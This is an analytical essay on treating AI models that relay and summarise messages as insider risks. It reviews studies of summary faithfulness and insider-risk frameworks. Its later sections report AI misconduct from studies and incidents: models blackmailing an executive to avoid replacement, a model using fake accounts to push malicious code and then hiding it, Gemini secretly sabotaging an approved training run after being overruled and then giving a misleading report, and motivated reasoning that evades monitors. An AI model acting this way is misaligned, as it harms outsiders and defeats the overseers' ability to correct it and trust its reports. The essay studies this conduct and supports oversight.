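Strong models are very good at relaying a message in full. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote work briefs of twelve facts each, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due, and had a model reissue the whole brief six times in succession. A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and all of them when Zeng told it to convey every fact and to copy names, numbers and codes exactly. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

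Zeng also replaced one person's name with a false one halfway along some of the small model's chains. The false name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of those chains, again depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief gave the right name, so the later relays could not correct it and passed it on, as the honest telegraph stations did with the message from the corrupt one.

Losses are much larger when the model has to decide what matters. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in a short news story about library renovations, and an average of 8.8 remained after a hundred handovers. Most of the loss came in the first twenty handovers. The name of the city always survived, while hedges and disputed claims typically disappeared after a single handover. A tentative claim can thus become a plain assertion, which they call "certainty inflation". Models do not always make text more confident,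 however. In a separate test on texts about artificial sweeteners, cautious versions became more confident and overconfident versions became more cautious. Across the experiments, people rated relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

Editing also causes losses, and they accumulate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. They gave each model an edit and then its reverse, for example splitting a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After twenty edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had degraded an average of about 25% of the content. The average across all 19 was 50%. Weaker models mostly deleted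 material, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into material they kept, which is harder for a reader to notice.

These figures come from a deliberately severe test. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says that added checks can reduce the damage in working products, and that Python code lost less than 1% on average. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content in the original test, and GPT-5.4, released sixteen months later, preserved 71.5%.

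The 200 models on NC-Bench's *Text Editing* leaderboard, including several newer ones, average 95.6% for preservation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both score about 99%. The whole editing test has only eighteen scenarios, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of Laban and colleagues. Still, a model that lost 1% of a document at each edit would lose about 18% over twenty edits.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared three smaller models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with the 86 students who had written the essays. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. They also changed the essays' meaning more than the students did in their own revisions. Abdulhai and colleagues say the models frequently changed an author's conclusion, but give no rate.

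Among studies of AI summaries and answers about what people said, *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) is the closest to office use. It tested AI meeting assistants with questions about 20 meeting transcripts. GPT-5.2-chat gave an unfaithful or incomplete answer 5.2% of the time, GPT-4.1 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini 15.3%. The method searches for questions that a model is likely to get wrong, so ordinary questions would produce lower rates. In one comparison, it found failures in 7.1% of answers, against 2.9% for random questions. Overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities and statements credited to the wrong speaker made up more than 60% of the failures.

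Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims had no support in the source the summary cited. Someone who trusts such a citation will believe the source said something it did not.

Readers may miss such faults because fluent writing hides them. Liu and colleagues had people rate summaries by humans and by five recent models. The human summaries scored higher for faithfulness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

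An inaccurate summary may mislead even a reader who has seen the original. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who asked two consumer AI systems to summarise short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of the twenty summaries left out the collision. After people watched a clip and then read a summary with a wrong detail, their memories shifted towards the summary.

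### Telling a deliberate change from a mistake

A misaligned model that wanted the finance director to switch systems early might drop "probably" from Ana's message. A model without that aim might drop it too, since hedges are among the first words a model cuts when it shortens a message. The most common mistakes in the meeting study, such as overconfident paraphrases and statements attributed to the wrong speaker, would also help a model that meant to deceive. An investigator could not tell from a single altered message which kind of model had produced it.

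Two natural grounds for suspicion are weak. One is that the changes all favour the same side. The three models that edited the student essays all pushed them towards support for self-driving cars, and nobody has suggested that they had a plan. The other is a serious change after a long clean record. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from a few large failures, and that the models reproduced documents almost perfectly in between.

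Automatic checkers also make errors. Khairy and colleagues used a model to grade the meeting assistants' answers. In a validation test, about 15% of the answers it flagged were acceptable, and it missed 19% of the real failures. If deliberate changes are rare, most of what such a checker flags will be innocent.

Better records would help with part of the problem. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on models that edit text through a series of cursor movements, warns that such models can make small, targeted changes to a text's meaning or attribution. It urges researchers to prioritize edit provenance, the record of where each change came from. Such a record could show which model removed "probably" and when, but not why. Clinesmith, for example, admitted making his change but maintained that it matched his understanding of the facts.

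A pattern that innocent error does not easily explain would be stronger evidence. For example, hedges might be missing only from copies sent to people who cannot open the original. Detecting such a pattern requires many messages, and a model that made a single well-chosen change would not leave one.

If ordinary errors were rarer, even a single change would be more informative. If an honest relay almost never dropped the words "until I confirm", their absence would be worth investigating. Strong models told to copy exactly are already close to that standard. Summarising is much further from it, because a summary always leaves something out.

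## How well the insider concept fits a model

A company that finds a false sentence in a digest could call it a software fault and pass it to the people who maintain the software. If it called the model an insider, the problem would go to the people who watch for spies and embezzlers, and they would ask different things about it. The argument for using the insider label has four steps:

1. Organisations give models authorised access to their information, systems and people.
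2. Models can use that access in ways the organisation does not want.
3. Insider programmes exist to deal with harm that comes through authorised access.
4. Insider programmes should therefore cover models.

### The Apollo memorandum

In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues argued to the US government that AI models meet the official definitions of an insider. They reduce those definitions to two elements: an insider has authorised access, and takes actions that can do damage, whether or not on purpose.

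Few people would dispute that a model can have an insider's access. According to the memorandum, US guidance also counts an insider's "special understanding" of an organisation. A model that has summarised a plant's maintenance notes for a year, and can look back over them, could work out which pumps matter and which managers ask questions.

In support of the second premise, Pistillo and colleagues cite leaking, blackmail and sabotage by models in research settings, though they acknowledge that such tests do not show how models behave at work. They also count ordinary mistakes, which alone are enough to make the premise true. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that recent incidents show models sometimes failing to behave as their developers intend. However, Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue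 AI* (2026) reports that most of the agent behaviour DeepMind's monitors flagged was not adversarial. The evidence therefore supports the premise much better as a claim about unwanted behaviour than about hostile behaviour.

The memorandum does not list altered messages among the harms. The closest harm it lists is sabotage, which it defines broadly enough to include tampering with a task. Most of its human examples took or leaked secrets, though one, the network engineer Terry Childs, denied San Francisco control over parts of its own network. Pistillo and colleagues cite Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, for her access to secrets, but do not discuss how she could have affected the assessments that other officials read.

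Most existing frameworks pose a problem for the third premise because they define an insider as "a person" or "personnel". An official who reads such a rule literally has no duty to examine a model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and suggest that it could make models a greater risk than staff, because programmes for staff are already running.

That last suggestion holds only if models are otherwise about as likely to do harm, which nobody has measured. Models do get some scrutiny. Graves points out that the National Security Agency has a centre for AI security and that the Pentagon tests the systems it buys. But Graves thinks none of this work fully establishes whether an agency can still trust a particular model, given its access and the adversaries who might exploit it.

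Pistillo and colleagues also say that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is reasonable as a claim about damage, since a leaked cable does the same harm whoever leaked it. But they also conclude that the models themselves have become indistinguishable from human personnel, which does not fit their own recommendations. They want agencies to test a model adversarially in the setting where it will work, which few employers could do with their staff, as well as monitor it continuously and write down in advance which behaviour will end its access.

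So the four steps support extending an insider programme to cover models, but they do not show that its existing methods will work on them.

### Microsoft's position

Microsoft adopted the insider label in October 2026 on a weaker premise than malice. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, its chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), urged companies to treat models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He added that ordinary software maintenance is not enough, because engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to particular code but cannot yet do the same for a model's output.

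Nine days later Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, said more bluntly that frontier models "cannot be trusted" (Firoz, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses*). She argued that developers train models to get results and do not optimise them around an organisation's norms or judgment. She calls the danger the "agentic insider".

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the argument. On the day of Gallot's post it released a set of security products, which Nadim Abdo, a company vice-president, announced in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). Riley (2026) explains in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that the products give each AI agent a risk score. The score rises as the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended, and a higher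 score brings tighter limits. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Microsoft applies the argument to its own products too, since GitHub Copilot is among the agents its tools look for.

These controls suit an agent that might delete a database better than one that relays messages. An agent with a rising score may first lose the ability to change anything but keep its read access. Even then, the digest model could leave the pressure limit out of its digest. Another rule stops an agent from holding more authority than the person it works for, but the digest model needs only the plant manager's own authority to omit the limit.

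Some of Nadella's general principles are more useful here. No model should be responsible for verifying its own work, and every meaningful action should leave evidence that people can read and nobody can tamper with. Nadella concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people trust the model least. That standard is hard for a digest to meet, because a manager who does not trust the digest at all has to read the forty notes.

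### Eight ways in which insiders differ

Martin and Mercer give the most detailed comparison of human and AI insiders. They say that known human insiders differ from one another mainly in intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing and access. They add vulnerability, physicality and accountability, and argue that all eight make sense for an AI system, though the underlying causes may be very different.

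Access means how much harm an insider could do with what the organisation has already provided. Martin and Mercer expect models to have more of it than people, because organisations deploy them to process large volumes of data. But when a model relays messages between colleagues, the amount of data it can open is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A model that can open the whole company archive but writes reports nobody reads is less dangerous than one that can open only maintenance notes but writes the one version the manager acts on. Graves's phrase "insider-like position" describes this risk better than a list of permissions would.

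A person is an intentional insider if they do something harmful that they know is illicit. For a model, Martin and Mercer instead consider its design and instructions, or emergent behaviour that nobody asked for. For the manager, a missing pressure limit does the same harm whichever of these caused it.

External influence is the extent to which somebody else directs the insider, as the Blancs directed the telegraph operators. A model that relays messages is unusually exposed to this because its job is to read other people's text. Anyone who can write to the manager can also try to put an instruction to the model in the message. The model might follow an instruction to ignore its employer, whereas a secretary who opened a letter telling her to do so would show it to her employer.

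Most known human insiders become inclined to do harm after they join. A model could have that inclination when it arrives, since an outsider might have tampered with it beforehand, although Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that such tampering is detectable. It could also develop the inclination later, when it processes new data or when well-meaning developers revise its instructions. An update can also replace the model while the plant still calls it "the digest assistant", which has no close human parallel. Martin and Mercer warn that a refreshed system may get less scrutiny than the original did.

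Covertness is the degree to which harmful actions stay hidden. Martin and Mercer think an AI insider might be harder to detect than a person, partly because its training data may have included every published insider case. When a model relays messages, an alteration can stay hidden without anyone trying to hide it, because the manager cannot see that a pressure limit is missing, whether the model removed it deliberately or lost it by accident. Martin and Mercer's claim that covertness implies some deception, and deception some intention, therefore does not hold for a relay.

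Human vulnerabilities include the fears and loyalties that recruiters exploit. Models also have weaknesses. Martin and Mercer cite research that found nearly all mainstream models of the time tended to flatter their users. A model with that tendency, asked to pass an engineer's warning to a manager, could change it into something the manager would rather read.

Being unable to act physically limits a model less when it relays messages, because the people who receive them can act on them. Martin and Mercer say that most AI systems have little scope for sabotage because they need something else, such as an industrial control system, to act on the physical world. For the model relaying messages here, that something else is the manager, who turns the pump up to eight bar by hand.

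Courts can punish a person for a crime or negligence, but Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable. They also see no agreement on who should answer for its actions in the meantime.

### A model has no debts

Programmes for detecting human insiders look for reasons why somebody might betray their employer, such as debt or a grudge. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, lived far beyond his visible means, and according to Graves a financial investigation helped to catch him. Investigators cannot make similar checks on a model, because it has no finances or career.

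Martin and Mercer accept that suspicious associates and large debts have no direct equivalent in a model. They suggest looking instead at its training data and the values its developers gave it afterwards, and they compare its place of origin to a job applicant's nationality. These analogies are loose, because an employer can infer from a large debt that a particular person is under pressure, but knowing that a model trained on a lot of unreliable text is little help in predicting which messages it will change, or in whose favour.

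Guessing at likely motives may not help. In *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind publication about models with planted goals, having a goal at all mattered more than what the goal was. This result counts against drawing up a list of suspicious goals, though planted goals may not resemble those that models acquire by themselves.

How much an insider programme loses when applied to a model depends on how well its motive indicators work on people. Martin and Mercer, who want them to work, say practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable ones. Even narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

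### Whether a model can betray anyone

By Martin and Mercer's definition, an insider betrays trust. Yet they doubt that language models can deceive in the ordinary sense, because the models lack human-like consciousness. They write that such models are, strictly speaking, "bullshitters rather than outright liars", meaning that the models neither know nor care whether a statement is true. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025) said that AIs can cause harm intentionally, and mentioned research on scheming.

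The official definition of an insider includes people who do harm unwittingly, so a model could fit it without knowledge or intent. But it is then unclear why a faulty spreadsheet would not fit too. A spreadsheet that shows the wrong pressure limit has legitimate access and misleads the manager, and the label would not be useful if it covered every broken tool.

Graves treats a system as a matter for counterintelligence when it has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. An engineer can open the spreadsheet and read its formula, but nobody wrote the rule by which the digest model selects which of forty notes get a line. Consciousness is not part of Graves's test, and the test would also exclude much AI, such as a model that only sorts incoming mail by department.

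Intent still matters in one practical way. An organisation needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it is likely to be caught, because a sample of its work will be misleading if it does. An investigator can look for this difference in behaviour without deciding whether the model intended anything.

### One model in many posts

Copies of one model can hold thousands of jobs at once, whereas an employee usually holds one, so a model can pose a greater insider risk even if it is no more likely than a person to go wrong.

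Suppose an organisation has 1,000 posts for relaying messages, and any candidate for a post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being untrustworthy. If 1,000 unconnected people fill the posts, the expected number of untrustworthy relays is one, and the chance of having at least one is about 63%. If a single model fills every post, and is untrustworthy in all of them if it is untrustworthy in any, the expected number is still one. But the organisation then has a 99.9% chance of having no untrustworthy relays and a 0.1% chance of having 1,000.

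In the first organisation, a manager who doubts a digest can ask another colleague, who is almost certainly honest. In the second, the manager might ask another assistant and take its agreement as confirmation, but that assistant is the same model, so its agreement adds little independent evidence. Nadella's principle of model diversity, that an important outcome should never depend on one model alone, is meant to prevent this kind of dependence, though models from different companies may still share some faults.

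Acting on a suspicion also disrupts more work when it concerns a model. Suspending a clerk removes one worker, while withdrawing a model could stop work in every office that uses it. On a platform as widely used as GenAI.mil, an official with a modest doubt about one model would have to weigh that doubt against interrupting a great deal of work.

Copying also helps investigators, because a fault in one copy of a model is a reason to examine the rest, whereas interviewing one clerk reveals nothing about the honesty of another. The copies will not all behave alike, because each has its own instructions and handles different messages. It may make most sense, then, to keep an insider file on each deployment, recording the model version, its instructions, what it reads and who relies on what it writes.

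### A model has nothing to lose

Clinesmith risked prison when he altered the liaison's email. The threat did not stop him, but similar threats presumably stop many others. Even a small chance of being caught and losing a career can deter an employee from rewriting a colleague's message, so occasional checks can protect many messages that nobody checks.

Without a penalty, an occasional check can do much less. It may reveal a fault in the messages it covers, but it gives the model no reason to be careful with the others. A scheming model might still avoid changes it expected someone to notice, if discovery would interfere with its goal. This would be a kind of deterrence, but it wouldn't depend on the law, and it would push the model towards altering messages that nobody checks.

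Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders by persuading them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. This could discourage a foreign intelligence service, but it does nothing about a model whose unintended goal came from its training.

The law can also hold the people around a model liable. Nadella says that an organisation using a model remains responsible, whatever assurances the provider gives. Liability might well make a company more careful about where it uses a model to relay messages, but it would not affect how the model words them.

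### What an employer can do to a model

A model is a far better test subject than an employee. Martin and Mercer describe language models as endlessly patient and point out that automated tests run very quickly. An investigator could give the engineer's note to a copy of the digest model a thousand times, changing only the receiving manager's name or whether that manager tends to open originals. A human clerk given the same series of notes would soon guess what was going on.

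The investigator may also be able to look inside the model. Graves observes that an institution can watch a human officer's behaviour and finances but never the officer's thoughts, whereas researchers can study a model's training data and internal numbers. Anthropic has a tool that translates some of this internal activity into ordinary language, and in some cases the translation has shown something the model's visible answer left out. Graves cautions that the tool does not read a model's mind.

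Testing copies of a model is the best reply to the objections about motive and deterrence, because an organisation that can observe a model's disposition directly has less need of indirect signs and threats. The reply is weaker in practice, because a test covers only the situations the tester thought of, and the copy may not encounter the situations that the working model does. The AI Security Institute also reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

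Another limit is that the developer can probe the model's internal workings, but the agency or company that uses it often cannot. Graves notes that the laboratories can see things the agencies need to know, while the agencies hold the classified files and understand the mission. A plant that rents its digest model from a vendor can run unlimited test notes through the model, but would probably have to ask the vendor for anything more.

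Graves does not think any of this makes AI safer than people by default, but it does raise the standard of care. An institution that could have inspected a trusted subject and chose not to will struggle to defend that choice afterwards.

### Access and position, motive and character

Deciding whether to trust a person usually involves judging their character. Martin and Mercer use a framework with four parts: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They find good intentions the least clear of the four when applied to AI, and think the other three apply reasonably well. Competence and consistency do seem to apply, because an organisation can measure both by comparing a model's summaries with the original messages.

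Integrity, in Martin and Mercer's sense of ethical conduct, is more doubtful. Twenty years of honest service are good evidence about a clerk because people's characters are fairly stable, but a model's clean record covers one version under one set of instructions and may not apply after the next update. Martin and Mercer also warn that people will trust a model too much if it is nearly always right, and so might miss one very damaging falsehood.

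Some of the measures that Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt, such as the common guidelines officials use to judge whether a person is fit to hold secrets, depend on a life history that a model does not have. Others, such as deciding in advance which behaviour ends a model's access and having a procedure for withdrawing it, require no theory of the model's character.

The insider concept's treatment of access and position applies to a model almost unchanged. For a model, as for a clerk, an investigator can establish what the relay reads, who receives its version, and whether those people ever see the original. Even before anyone knows whether a message has been altered, the investigator can use these answers to judge how much harm an alteration could do. At the pump plant, the digest would rank high for potential harm even if the model had never made a mistake, because the manager sets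 the pressure from the digest and doesn't open the engineer's note.

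## Evidence that models misuse legitimate access

A model that writes the plant manager's digest could do a great deal of harm, but this doesn't show that it would. Researchers have looked for evidence in simulated companies, where a model can act against a fictional employer without hurting anyone. Since July 2026, they have also had evidence from an incident that involved real people.

### The simulated company

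In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for when a model acting on its own chooses to do harm in pursuit of a goal. The company tested 16 models, all now more than a year old, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

Each model played "Alex", an assistant that oversaw a fictional company's email. It could read every message and send its own without approval. From the emails it learned that Kyle, an executive, was going to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was turning towards a global outlook that the replacement shared. To make honest persuasion look hopeless, the researchers wrote into the scenario that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of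 the board.

Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. These are the shares of runs in which seven of the models tried to blackmail Kyle:

| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
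| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

In a second scenario, someone claiming to represent a rival company asked each model for confidential defence blueprints. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%, even though the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace it.

Anthropic also ran control versions with neither a threat nor a goal conflict. No model blackmailed anyone in these, and only one leaked anything, once in a hundred runs. The controls show that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour, rather than access to a secret alone.

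The experiments recorded the models' threatening emails, but the motive behind them is an inference. Anthropic calls the behaviour deliberate because the models often noted the ethical problem in their written reasoning and then went ahead. But it acknowledges that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's behaviour. For the runs with no goal conflict, it suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the story in the emails.

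A sceptic could fairly call the scenario a trap, because the researchers kept rewriting it to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short stack of emails. Anthropic concedes that a model may have used the affair only because the scenario included it. The rates therefore describe what these models did under one particular kind of pressure, and don't estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail someone.

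The models might also have been playing along with what they recognised as fiction. To examine this, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. One would expect the opposite from a model that misbehaved only because nothing was at stake, though a model's statement about its situation may be as unreliable as the rest of its reasoning.

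Blackmail is also a poor stand-in for altering a message, because the victim has to know about it. In one run that came closer, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system and citing a company policy that did not exist. If she had been real, she would have believed that the company had decided to tell her.

Instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96%, but only to 37%.

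### Why newer Claude models stopped blackmailing

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The paper attributed this to changes in training, particularly teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour as well as showing it examples.

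One set of training examples reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics lowered the rate to 3%. Examples of "difficult advice", in which someone other than the AI faces the dilemma, produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text. In a separate comparison, training on a large body of material about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

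These comparisons are good evidence that training changed the scores, but it is less certain that training changed behaviour elsewhere to the same degree. Haiku 4.5 is the first model in the run of perfect scores. In its release document, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of an expanded version of the evaluation. The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency.

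Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but that in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Summarising maintenance notes is very different from facing a dilemma about blackmail, so a near-zero blackmail rate is weak evidence that a model used as a relay will summarise the notes faithfully.

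### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off developers' usual filters against cyberattacks. The institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took action on the live internet against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

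In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It then created several fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

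The institute had allowed internet access so that models could download tools, and Mythos 5 used it to deceive people. This was misuse of legitimate access rather than an escape, although the person it deceived was a stranger to the institute, not a colleague. Mythos 5 also wrote its own messages and did not change anything another person had written. Its fake accounts did involve a kind of false attribution, because they made one party look like several.

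Nobody designed this test to tempt a model into dishonesty, so the complaint about traps is weaker here than for the simulated company. The conditions were still unusual, because the model's task was to attack a network and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. Even so, a model that is already trying to break into a network seems more likely to deceive somebody than one that is shortening memos.

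### Replaying the incident

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines why the model behaved as it did, and whether it had failed to respect limits it should have recognised. It draws on experiments reported by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to describe them that way, its conduct would seem much less serious.

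During a long task, software periodically summarizes a model's work so far, and the model continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs when the summary contained sixteen such facts. Yet when the researchers gave it only about four facts and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

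Most of the other models in the comparison showed the same gap between answers and behaviour, though Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models. A model that relays colleagues' messages in a digest might also agree that leaving out a pressure limit would misrepresent the engineer, and leave it out anyway, so an organisation would learn little about its honesty by interviewing it.

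When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. It took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers, it treated the year, 2026, as evidence that the world was made up. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to continue.

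The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. The one-sided errors are well documented, but the motive is harder to establish. The researchers describe their evidence about its origin in training as relatively indirect, and they had to rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which nobody can check independently.

If they are right, a relay could do serious damage without scheming. Suppose a model writing a digest decided that a warning was out of date because leaving it out made the digest easier to keep short. Its written reasoning would contain a sincere-looking explanation, which a monitor might accept. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic concluded its own monitor would probably have missed the problem in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning justified what it did.

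The original summaries also wrongly used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and parts of the real internet. The researchers had to replace these words before they could run a fair experiment. So in the incident, a summary had carried a false belief from one stage of the model's work to the next. Nobody has shown that this was deliberate.

### Are later models better?

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

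| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from awareness of being tested.

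By contrast, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than it looks, because when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on a real network. Its actions still went beyond the task it was authorized to do.

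Models have also overstepped outside staged tests, though less seriously. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

In September, Anthropic reported on a much larger search for incidents in which a model reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The company used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found four serious cases, all of which it already knew about. This suggests that severe incidents of that kind are rare. The result doesn't show whether models alter messages, because the search began with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which a digest with a missing warning would not contain.

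### The closest tests to an altered message

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation that more closely resembles a relay's position. Models played a research agent at a fictional AI laboratory, where the team had approved inputs for a training run that would remove some of a model's internal representations linked to introspection. The agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it.

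In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the approved inputs with zeros, so that the procedure had no effect. It then reported truthfully that the run had completed successfully, but did not mention the replaced inputs. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the report had omitted any changes, Gemini admitted what it had done and said it had hidden its actions to avoid detection.

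Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, overrode the team in 13 of 20 runs but told them every time. It disobeyed its instructions without scheming, and the team could have simply reversed what it did.

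This study provides more evidence of intent than most of the others. Before acting, Gemini wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should therefore intervene subtly. Its later report is consistent with that plan. Its reasoning may still be an unreliable guide to its intent, and in 12 of the 20 runs it mentioned that the situation might be a test. The secret changes were about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8), but there were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion mattered.

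Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they refined this scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using the rates to rank models. Other tests of models in laboratory roles have had better results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of research in the four models they examined.

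Gemini's substitution is close to altering a colleague's message. The team decided what should go into the training run, and the agent delivered something else as though it were theirs. But the recipient was a computer program, and the agent deceived the team whose choice it had replaced. The equivalent at the pump plant would be a model dropping the engineer's pressure limit from the digest and telling the engineer that the warning had gone through.

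In another simulation, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing down a company. At the founder's request, it removed a $35,000 payment to him from a list of the company's assets and replaced it with a vague entry about reserves. It also drafted a reply to an investor that left the payment out. But it refused when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes to imply that the directors had approved the payment. One transcript is not enough to show that the model would make the same choices again, and in another run it refused to send the investors the misleading figure at all.

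The same work includes a case study of models that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Anyone who relies on such a label instead of reading the transcript is in much the same position as a manager who relies on a digest.

None of these studies measured how often a model that relays messages between colleagues secretly changes them. They do make the behaviour hard to dismiss, because a model that can replace an approved file and report success has the skills to leave a pump's pressure limit out of a summary of maintenance notes and call the summary complete. It would also need a reason to do so. The agent in the laboratory had lost an argument about an experiment it opposed, and most models that summarise maintenance notes have no comparable reason to alter them.

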